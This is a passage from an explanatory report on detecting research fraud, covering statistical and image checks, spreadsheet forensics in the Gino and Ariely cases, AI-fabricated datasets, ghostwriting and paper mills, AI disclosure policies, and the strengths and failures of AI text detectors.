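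The 44% can't be read as a fraud rate, because Carlisle's definition of false data included impossible values and incorrect calculations, which can be honest errors, and he made the judgements alone. The journal also at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious, which inflates the gap between the two groups. His breakdown by country offers a fairer comparison. In spring 2019 the journal began to request spreadsheets routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials, including China. Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 Chinese trials before the change and in 23 of 49 after it. Access to the spreadsheets is a much more likely explanation for the rise than a sudden fivefold increase in false data.

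Carlisle's own baseline test would have missed most of the 73 trials with false data, because 61 of them had a combined p-value above 0.01. He concluded that editors should review individual patient data before they publish any randomised trial. For nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* requested both data and statistical code for every trial it sent to peer reviewers, according to *Ask, and it shall be given you*.

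### Repeated images

In biology the evidence is often a photograph. Western blots, for example, show proteins as dark bands on a membrane. Two samples may produce similar bands, but they will not produce the same specks and ragged edges in the same places. An examiner looks for these matches in images that supposedly show different samples, allowing for rotation, mirroring, cropping and changes in contrast. The examiner then asks the authors for the uncropped originals. Physicists used the same reasoning when they recognised the repeated noise in Schön's graphs.

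*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, 2016) examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Bik screened the images by eye, and her co-authors checked her findings. They found problematic duplications in 3.8% of the papers, with rates from 0.3% to 12.4% in individual journals. At least half of the problematic papers had features that suggested deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered copy. In the rest, an author may have inserted the wrong file.

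The 3.8% excludes any fabrication that did not involve copying. An author who photographs one sample and labels it as another produces an original image, so a search for duplicates will not find it. Software now does much of this screening. The law firm Choate warns in *Pros and Cons of AI Tools in Research Integrity Issue Detection* (2026) that allegations based on AI screening often fail to allow for poor image quality or for older research whose original records no longer exist.

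### Traces in spreadsheets

The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson run the blog Data Colada, where they have examined the data files behind several famous psychology papers. One, published in 2012, claimed that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom. Its five authors included Francesca Gino, then at Harvard Business School, and Dan Ariely of Duke University.

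One of the paper's experiments used mileage reports from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. In 2021 Data Colada and a group of anonymous researchers showed that the distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none above. Normally, most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive much more. Customers' earlier odometer readings included many round numbers, but the later ones had no more than chance would produce. Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria, and the Calibri records closely matched Cambria records with mileages up to 1,000 higher. Data Colada concluded that someone had copied records and used a random number generator to disguise the copies and create the later readings.

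The file could not show who had done this. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer and said the numbers had come from the company, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data* (2023). The insurer, The Hartford, said in 2023 that someone had changed its data after it supplied them. Ariely denies falsifying data and has said a Duke investigation found no evidence that he did. The journal retracted the paper in 2021.

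Two years later, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) argued in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone else had tampered with another experiment in the same paper. They wrote that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing its data. The rows were sorted by experimental group and participant number, except for a few that were out of order or duplicated, and eight of those exceptions showed a very large effect in the direction the paper predicted.

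An Excel file contains a hidden list, the calculation chain, of the order in which Excel calculates formulas. If someone moves a row, its formulas usually keep their old place in this list. Participant 7 appeared in row 70, among people who had signed at the bottom, but that row's formula came between those for participants 3 and 10 in the chain, both of whom were in the control group. This suggests that someone moved participant 7 from one group to the other. However, different edits can produce the same chain, as Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* explains, and Simonsohn and colleagues could not explain every oddity they found. The chain is strongest as evidence when other evidence supports it, as the participant numbers do here.

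Harvard's investigators had better evidence on a 2020 study of professional networking. Its 599 participants had rated how "dirty" or "inauthentic" an event made them feel and described it in their own words. Data Colada had noticed that some ratings contradicted the descriptions. One participant wrote "dirty" but had apparently given the lowest possible rating for feeling dirty. Harvard then compared the file Gino had posted with the one in her account at Qualtrics, the online survey service. In *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) counts 104 participants whose ratings of such feelings differed between the two files. The effect Gino and her co-authors had reported existed only in the posted file.

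Gino suggested that the posted file might be genuine and that someone with access to her account had altered the Qualtrics data. Simmons tested this by comparing the 104 participants' words with their ratings in both files. The words matched the Qualtrics ratings and contradicted the posted ones, so an intruder would have had to turn nonsensical answers into sensible ones. That is hard to believe, but the test does not show who changed the posted file.

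Gino denies misconduct. In a court filing, she argued that Harvard had relied on "mere speculation" and that the discrepancies came from simple errors or from the university's misreading of the data (Poets&Quants, *Francesca Gino’s Best Case Against the Harvard Business School*, 2025). Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university. The judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim and says that experts on both sides disagreed with the timeline of computer files that Harvard used in the networking case (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, 2026).

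Harvard alleges that Gino fabricated a file in 2023 to support her defence. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) explains the reasoning of Harvard's expert. Excel recorded that the file was last saved in 2023, but the computer's operating system recorded 2010. Copying a file can make the system's date later than Excel's, but not earlier, so the expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. Gino has sworn that it is genuine and that she found it among materials from her former office. Harvard's counterclaim is still pending.

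Another of Ariely's papers, published with Klaus Wertenbroch in 2002, reported that evenly spaced deadlines improve people's work. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) examined files that Ariely's email account had sent to another researcher in 2006. In a proofreading experiment, 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of three texts. People who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next, whereas in a replication the results on different texts were closely related. Only 11.7% of participants' estimates of how long they had worked were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication.

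The second experiment compared the grades of students on a course. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, worked out that each final grade was an average of five components. This rule fitted everyone in one class and 36 of 49 students in the other. The remaining 13 grades differed from this average by whole numbers, and 12 of these differences favoured the hypothesis. After correcting the 13 grades, the bloggers could reproduce a statistic from a 2001 draft of the paper, which shows that the changes came after that draft. A reviewer had asked for the analysis that the changed grades supported.

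Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked for a retraction, and the journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Ariely said in a video that "these data cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how it had happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In a written statement, *An Update* (2026), he said that neither his records nor his memory could settle the questions.

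### Data and images made by AI

In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to invent patient data showing that one eye operation worked better than another. *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the data. Many patients' names did not match their sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements taken before surgery did not correlate with those taken after it. A person inventing data carelessly might have made the same mistakes, and similar correlations were missing from the proofreading data.

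Taloni and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, then tried to remove such signs. They had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 checks on them, of which 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication, such as weekend appointments and wrongly calculated ages. Next, they gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws and had it create 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 checks (5%) on the new datasets found signs of fabrication, and some of the datasets passed as authentic. Models have become far more capable since the experiment in November 2024, so a fabricator could probably do better today.

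Most of the tests in this section depend on a fabricator's carelessness. Someone who makes up a mean may choose an impossible one, but if a model generates every participant's answers and calculates the mean from them, the result will always pass GRIM. Groups drawn at random from simulated patients will show about as much imbalance as chance would produce. A model can also follow instructions to round numbers as often as people do and to make related measurements rise and fall together. A statistician could do all this before 2023, but it took skill and time.

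The tests will still catch people who don't take this trouble, and a fabricator cannot be sure which checks an examiner will run. An expert in the field may also notice an implausible detail that the fabricator never thought to specify. But a clean result is now weaker evidence that the data are real, especially when an author had a strong motive to cheat. AI text detectors cannot replace these tests because they analyze wording and don't work on columns of numbers.

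Generated images pose a similar problem because a duplicate search has no original to find. Jan Hartung and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed real and artificial images of tissue to more than 800 people. Experts did better than novices but could not reliably tell the images apart. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, tested 17 radiologists on X-rays. Only 41% noticed that some images were artificial before anyone told them. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly, which is well above chance but not accurate enough to support an accusation.

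Software may detect artificial images better than people do. Sara Mandelli and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, found that detectors could identify artificial blots with good accuracy even when their training data included none. But the generators in the study are now several years old, and a fabricator with access to a detector can keep producing images until one passes.

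When someone tampers with real data, an earlier version may survive, such as the Qualtrics file in the networking study or the 2001 draft of the deadlines paper. A dataset that a model generates from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with. An investigator must instead ask third parties whether the study took place, as Broockman and Kalla did with LaCour's survey firm, or check the logs if an AI agent supposedly ran the experiment.

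## Ghostwriters, paper mills and the record of disclosure rules

Researchers concealed help with their papers long before chatbots existed. Drug companies hired professional writers to draft articles that academics then signed, and paper mills, businesses that produce papers in bulk, still sell places on the author list. Both are undisclosed assistance, which is substantial work on a paper by a person, company or AI system that readers don't know about. The drug companies' own files revealed the ghostwriting, and similarities among papers revealed the mills. Undisclosed AI use may leave neither kind of evidence, and most journals rely on authors to declare it.

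### Ghostwriting for drug companies

One of the best-documented ghostwriting cases concerns Prempro, a hormone therapy for menopause made by the American company Wyeth. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued after developing breast cancer while taking it. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* intervened in the litigation and persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to reconstruct how Wyeth's articles came about. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but the documents she cites are public.

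Wyeth worked most closely with DesignWrite, a medical communications firm. DesignWrite's staff wrote a first draft and revised it to include Wyeth's comments before it went to the academic whose name would appear on it. DesignWrite then added any comments from the academic and helped to submit the article to a journal. Some academics insisted on contributing, while others simply signed off. One recruit asked whether the arrangement meant being "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer".

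DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and at first $20,000 for each of 20 review articles. It charged $10,000 to edit someone else's manuscript. The firm therefore distinguished editing from ghostwriting in its pricing, but nobody could have told from a published article which service it had provided. Between 1997 and 2003 it produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone drugs. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives the number of medical journals involved as 18.

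The concealment mattered because Wyeth had an interest in what the articles said. In 2002 a large randomised trial showed that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and did not prevent heart disease. Ghostwritten reviews from before and after the trial played down the cancer risk and promoted unproven uses, such as preventing dementia. A doctor who knew that Wyeth had commissioned a review could have read it more sceptically. The marketing team also wanted to keep some metabolic data out of the main paper on another product, because including them would make the paper "unusable for promotional purposes".

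Lawsuits over rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because of its heart risks, exposed much the same practice. According to the documents, Merck employees and hired publishing firms prepared manuscripts and then recruited academics as authors. Nearly all the published trial reports disclosed Merck's funding, but only half of the 72 review articles disclosed either the company's sponsorship or any payment to the author.

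Court files show how ghostwriting worked but not how common it was. In a survey published in 2011, Joseph Wislar and colleagues asked corresponding authors who had contributed to their 2008 articles in six leading medical journals. Their answers indicated that 7.9% of the articles had a ghost author, someone who qualified for authorship or helped write the paper but was not named in it. A similar survey of articles from 1996 had found 11.5%. Both figures are probably too low, since they depend on authors admitting to the practice.

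### How paper mills work

While DesignWrite wrote for a company with a product to promote, paper mills sell to researchers who need publications for their careers. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* explains that they may sell a whole manuscript to an existing team, or single places in the author list before or after a journal accepts the paper. Some also offer peer review and citations. The text and data are often copied or invented. Many mills pose as editing or translation firms, according to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), but they charge far more than real editors do.

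Unlike DesignWrite, a paper mill has to advertise to the public, and its advertisements can be used as evidence. *BuyTheBy* (2026) collects 18,710 mill advertisements with 51,812 dated prices. Anna Abalkina and colleagues gathered more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and matched them to published papers. According to a press release quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026), they found 1,720 problematic papers in 286 conference proceedings from IEEE, a large engineering publisher. At the worst-affected conference, almost a quarter of the papers were problematic. An advertisement that gives a paper's title before publication is unusually direct evidence, although it doesn't show which of the eventual authors paid.

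Mill papers can mislead people outside the universities that reward them. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill. Each had at least one co-author who listed the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network" as an affiliation. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

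### Finding mill papers in batches

Paper mills save money by reusing material. A single paper may look unremarkable, but the resemblance becomes obvious when an examiner compares dozens.

Some of the most recognisable signs are odd substitutes for standard terms. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) describes papers that contained "work process motor" where any specialist would write "workflow engine". Someone had replaced each word with a synonym, probably using paraphrasing software to get copied text past a plagiarism check. The three researchers found the first examples by chance, used them to find others, and then searched a database of full texts for 30 such phrases. Their screening tool now searches about 130 million articles for more than 7,000 phrases, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (Clausse, Cabanac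 and colleagues).

Finding new tortured phrases automatically is harder. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024), the best method caught 87% of them, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. An expert still has to check each one, because a phrase that is absurd in one field may be normal in another.

Mills also reuse images. In 2018 Jana Christopher, who screened images for a biomedical publisher, reported sets of manuscripts in which Western blots from supposedly unrelated experiments had the same background. The images linked manuscripts that, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, had no obvious authors or institutions in common. More recently, a journal retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats after its images turned up in 23 unrelated papers (Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis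 porn’* (2026)).

Many mills also seem to write from templates, changing only the name of the gene or disease. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise these similarities, using the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model classified 91% of papers correctly. When they applied it to 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, it flagged 261,245, or 9.9%.

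The share of cancer papers flagged is not the share that came from mills. Even if the model wrongly flagged only 2% of genuine papers, a collection of this size would yield about 50,000 false alarms. The presumably genuine papers also came largely from elite journals and Nordic countries, so the model may have learned to recognise a less polished style as well as the templates. The researchers tried to limit this by adding papers from China and Taiwan, and they describe a flag as a statistical screen, not an accusation.

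Investigators can also look for suspicious patterns among authors and editors. Genuine co-authors usually have a department, a supervisor or earlier work in common, while people who bought places on the same paper may have no other connection. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) proposes searching for such artificial groups. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues tested whether each of 18,329 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had accepted more papers that later attracted a retraction or public criticism than chance would explain. They also looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to the editors this test flagged.

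The researchers identified 45 editors this way. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but they handled 30.2% of the articles it later retracted. More than half had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. A high count does not prove that an editor cooperated with a mill, since an editor in a field that mills favour will receive more of their manuscripts. The researchers had enough data to check for this only in cell biology, where their conclusions held.

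Richardson and colleagues also estimated that the yearly number of suspected mill papers in their collection of 32,786 doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all publications. At those rates, mill output would grow about a hundredfold in a decade, while the literature as a whole would grow by about 60%. But the collection contains only papers that somebody has noticed, and people have been looking much harder recently. The researchers concede that mills may always have been large and escaped attention. The estimate is more reliable as evidence that known mill papers are accumulating faster than journals retract them.

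Retractions can take years, as they have at the journal *Bioengineered*. In early 2021 its publisher noticed a jump in submissions and repeated requests to change the author lists on papers already under review or accepted (Taylor & Francis, *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*). René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist at Radboud University, later examined about 900 of the journal's articles and found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of them (Pesquisa FAPESP). In May 2025 the Web of Science, an index that many universities use to decide which publications count, dropped the journal, which had retracted 86 papers since January 2022. The publisher stopped accepting new submissions that July and marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation. In October 2026, more than five years after the first warning signs, the journal retracted another 119 papers (Retraction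 Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

A publisher can retract a paper over problems with its provenance or peer review without proving that the data are false. *Science of the Total Environment* retracted 165 papers in the first nine months of 2026, most of them over suspicious changes of authorship or editors' conflicts of interest (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*, 2026).

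### What AI disclosure rules have achieved

Most journals with an AI policy let authors use AI for writing but require them to disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, is the largest test of such rules. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, of Peking University, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

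In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI-written papers, including the *Annals of Mathematics*, and two allowed AI without requiring disclosure. The researchers could find no policy for the remaining 1,529 journals. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

He and Bu estimated AI-assisted writing from word frequencies in the abstracts. This method can estimate the share for a group of papers but cannot classify any single paper. The share rose steeply from 2023. It grew fastest in the physical sciences, in countries where English is not the main language and in journals that publish mostly open-access articles. Growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without policies.

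To measure disclosure, the researchers obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, including 75,172 published since 2023. Only 76 of the papers published since 2023, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. In early 2023 the disclosure rate was only 0.01%, and by the first quarter of 2025 it had reached 0.43%. In that quarter, the estimated share of papers with AI-assisted writing was roughly 17%, about 40 times the share that disclosed it.

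The gap is so wide that errors in the estimate are unlikely to explain it, but the figure of 40 is imprecise. The sample contained only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the disclosure rate for that quarter is based on about 20 papers at most. The researchers looked for disclosures in the published papers, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Not all the authors who disclosed nothing were breaking a rule. Some published in journals without a policy, and the method cannot distinguish an abstract that a chatbot polished from one it wrote.

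The comparison between journals is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, so they could not compare papers from before and after. A journal that adopted its rule in late 2024 counted as having a policy, although most of its papers in the study were older than the rule. They acknowledge that some policies may not have had time to work. Also, a rule that permits AI but requires disclosure is not meant to reduce AI use, so similar growth in journals with and without policies doesn't show that the rule failed.

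The disclosures are a better measure. Two-thirds of the 76 papers with disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If roughly the same share of all the sampled papers appeared in journals with a policy, authors who had to disclose were no more likely to do so than other authors.

### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest several reasons why authors may not declare AI use. Many may not know the rules or how much use they have to declare. Others may fear that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality or examine the paper more harshly. Researchers also disagree about which uses are acceptable, so authors cannot be sure how a declaration will be received. The study did not survey authors, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

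Authors have an incentive not to disclose AI use, because disclosure is a risk with reviewers and staying silent is unlikely to have any consequences. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* does not require disclosure, on the grounds that its office cannot screen for AI consistently. This avoids a rule that burdens only honest authors, but readers learn nothing about how AI was used in the journal's papers.

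Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, thinks He and Bu are too forgiving. They call authors' hesitation a "cautious approach", but Glynn told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that he would call it "a lie". Glynn compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. Bu wants publishers to train researchers and invest in ways of detecting and validating AI use. Glynn does not think the findings justify detection software, and would rather publishers remove vague exemptions, such as the one for "light editing", and be quicker to retract papers with clear improper use.

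It is fair to call a false statement that no AI was involved "a lie", but the word is too harsh for an author who had a chatbot rewrite some paragraphs and honestly believed that this counted as light editing. Glynn's proposal would make such cases rarer, because an author cannot claim to be confused by a rule that covers all use. It would also require authors to declare trivial help, and readers might soon learn to ignore those declarations. However, clear rules do not reduce authors' fear of reviewers, and an author who wants to hide AI use can still do so.

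### What a chatbot session leaves behind

Undisclosed AI use resembles ghostwriting in that the named author may have contributed little more than approval, while readers wrongly assume that the author did the intellectual work. The comparison is weaker for bias. Wyeth paid for articles that served its marketing, whereas a researcher who uses a chatbot to write a paper usually has no hidden sponsor, and the greater danger is that nobody checked what the model wrote.

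Ghostwriting and undisclosed AI use differ even more in the evidence they leave. Fugh-Berman could cite drafts, emails and prices because two companies had kept them and a court could order their release. Several people at each company also knew who had written what. A researcher who has a chatbot draft a paper needs no contract or invoice, and nobody else has to know. The only full record may be the researcher's chat history, which the researcher may be able to delete. The chatbot's provider may have a copy, but a journal has no power to demand it, and few disputes over a paper reach court. If the researcher runs an open model on a private computer, no outside company is involved.

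The methods for finding paper mills don't fill this gap, because they depend on many papers from the same source, and one author using a chatbot doesn't produce such a batch. A popular model's writing patterns do appear across thousands of papers, which let He and Bu estimate its use, but an overall share of 17% is not evidence against any particular author.

AI may also help paper mills avoid detection. A language model can paraphrase copied text without producing tortured phrases, and an image generator can make a new blot for every paper. Advertisements, late changes of authorship and implausible groups of co-authors are harder to eliminate because they result from selling papers rather than writing them.

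Journals could get some of the missing evidence by asking for saved chat histories, which the University of Arizona already tells its researchers to keep. But a dishonest author could hand over only the harmless sessions, and the journal would have no independent list to check them against.

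## How AI text detectors work and how they fail

An editor who can't get an author's chat history can still check the manuscript for signs of AI use. Language models tend to use certain words and sentence patterns, and software can look for them. Some AI text detectors learn these patterns from labelled examples, while others measure how predictable the wording is. Researchers also count how often certain words appear across thousands of papers to estimate how many had AI help.

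### Learning from examples

To build a classifier, developers train a neural network to tell human text from AI text, using labeled examples of both. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the detector flags every text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. To get a false positive rate of 1%, developers can score several thousand texts written before ChatGPT and set the threshold so that only the top 1% exceed it. The rate then holds for similar texts, but it may be quite different for another field or another kind of writer.

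Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on real peer reviews from 2021 and on imitations by a DeepSeek model. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews for ICLR 2022, when hardly any reviewer could have used a chatbot, so it wrongly flagged very few early reviews. For ICLR 2025, it flagged 392 of 1,961 (20%). Nobody knows how many AI-written reviews it missed, because all the AI text it was trained on came from one model.

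### Measuring predictability

Another family of detectors needs no labelled examples. A language model works by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. After "our results are consistent with previous", it gives "studies" a high probability and "rumours" a very low one. Text from a language model tends to contain likely words throughout, while people make surprising choices more often. The simplest detectors of this kind average the logarithms of the probabilities over all *n* words of a text:

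average = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(word | preceding words)

The closer this average is to zero, the more predictable the text is and the more likely the detector is to flag it as machine-written. But people also write predictable prose, especially in abstracts full of stock phrases, so the detector can flag their work too. Later detectors therefore compare the text's predictability with a baseline. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of alternatives the model might have produced in the same places. Binoculars uses two related models and checks whether the text is more predictable to one model than the other model's predictions are.

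### Counting words across a literature

Word-frequency methods, such as the one He and Bu used, work "without labelling any document" (*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, 2026). Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak applied one to about 1.2 million biomedical papers in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). They used 379 marker words, including "delves" and "these", that had become much more common since ChatGPT's release. For each word, they extended the 2018–2022 trend in a straight line to estimate how many papers would contain it if nobody used a language model.

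In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. Let *q* be the observed share and *h* the expected share. Let *a* be the unknown share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, and *b* the base rate, here the share of abstracts with AI help. Then:

*q* = (1 − *b*) × *h* + *b* × *a*, so *b* = (*q* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*)

Nobody can observe *a*, but it cannot exceed 1, so the base rate must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*), which is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. To get a closer estimate, the researchers counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. Almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one such word, so *a* is close to 1 and the minimum is a reasonable estimate of the base rate. The method came within two percentage points of the true rate on simulated data. It gave 77% for the real papers from 2025 as a whole and 89% for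 those from December.

Other estimates are much lower. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, found AI-modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated that about 730,000 more papers than expected contained marker words in 2024, just over 12% of that year's world output. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives 26.9% for abstracts in that field in 2025, and He and Bu's estimate for early 2025 was 17%.

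Differences in field and date explain part of the spread, and differences in method explain much of the rest. Gray's surplus is a minimum, like the 17-point gap for "these". Liang and colleagues compare real papers with samples they had a model write, so their result depends on the model and the instructions it was given. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies of this type estimated 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from early 2024.

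Even the 89% needs checking, because the method can find AI use where there is none. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) tested it on astronomy papers using ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". There is no reason to expect language models to favour these words, so the estimate of AI use should have been close to zero, but it was 51%. The typical paper had grown by about 40% in ten years, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

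Longer papers may also have inflated the biomedical figure of nine-tenths. But Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random passages with a fixed length of 255 words, and estimated AI help in 68% of those from Discussion sections in December 2025. About two-thirds is therefore a safer estimate for biomedicine.

Saad and Ting counted marker words in proportion to each paper's length. They used 392 papers whose authors had declared AI use to learn how often AI-assisted papers contain these words. They estimated that 54% of astronomy papers had AI help with the writing in 2025, and 87% in the first half of 2026. Under other assumptions, the 2025 figure ranged from 36% to about 80%. Authors declared AI use in only 0.81% of the 2025 papers. Almost all the declarations mentioned grammar, clarity or language editing, so these estimates do not measure the share of papers that a machine wrote.

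Marker words don't stay useful for long. Saad and Ting found that AI-assisted papers used them 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. "Delve" became less common after mid-2024, once it was widely known as a sign of ChatGPT, while "underscore" kept rising. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that such words come and go as the models change, and that the shift affects only slightly more than a thousand words. A researcher estimating AI use across a field can measure this fading and correct for it, but an editor judging one manuscript can't.

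### What a new model does to a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how well detectors work on text from new models. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list.

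The researchers trained classifiers to tell the rewrites from the originals and set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. They compared four ways of maintaining a detector, which differ only in the rewrites it has learned from:

| Rewrites used for training | Share of rewrites the detector caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | Median of 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | Median of 99.3% |
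| Earlier versions from the same company only | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The company's oldest version in the study, with no updates | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions; 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

The third row is the usual situation, because authors start to use a new model before anyone has collected examples of its writing. Most of the time this did little harm to detection, but the detectors failed on GPT-5, the first of a new generation at OpenAI, and on Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026. Muse-Glimmer's writing can be detected, since a detector trained on it caught 97.4% of the model's rewrites. Training on earlier Meta models had prepared detectors poorly for it.

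Vocabulary goes a long way towards explaining the failures. For every pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies *P* and *Q* of the rewrites using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure first averages the two distributions to get *M* and then calculates how far each is from the average:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if the two versions use all words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The greater the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. As an early warning, a journal could have each new model rewrite some old abstracts and retest the detector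 if the vocabulary has shifted a lot.

Training only on the newest models doesn't solve the problem. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and journals still receive and publish text from many generations of models. A high score on a fixed set of models also doesn't show how well a detector would do on the next one. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, report 99.61% accuracy in detecting AI-written peer reviews, but all their AI reviews came from GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

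An institution might try to cover every model at once. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. If each detector had independently flagged 1% of human abstracts, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, so the detectors often flagged the same ones. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

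False flags fell from 11.9% to 1.1% when the researchers set one common threshold for the 23 detectors together. The combination still caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites, though it missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. This is a better compromise than either of the others, but someone has to collect rewrites from every new model to keep it working.

### Free and commercial detectors

Few journals will train their own detector. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four that anyone can download, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and all four missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. Commercial products do better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with a free detector. Pangram, which NeurIPS has since used to screen submissions, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It also detected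 most AI text that the researchers had disguised with "humanizer" software.

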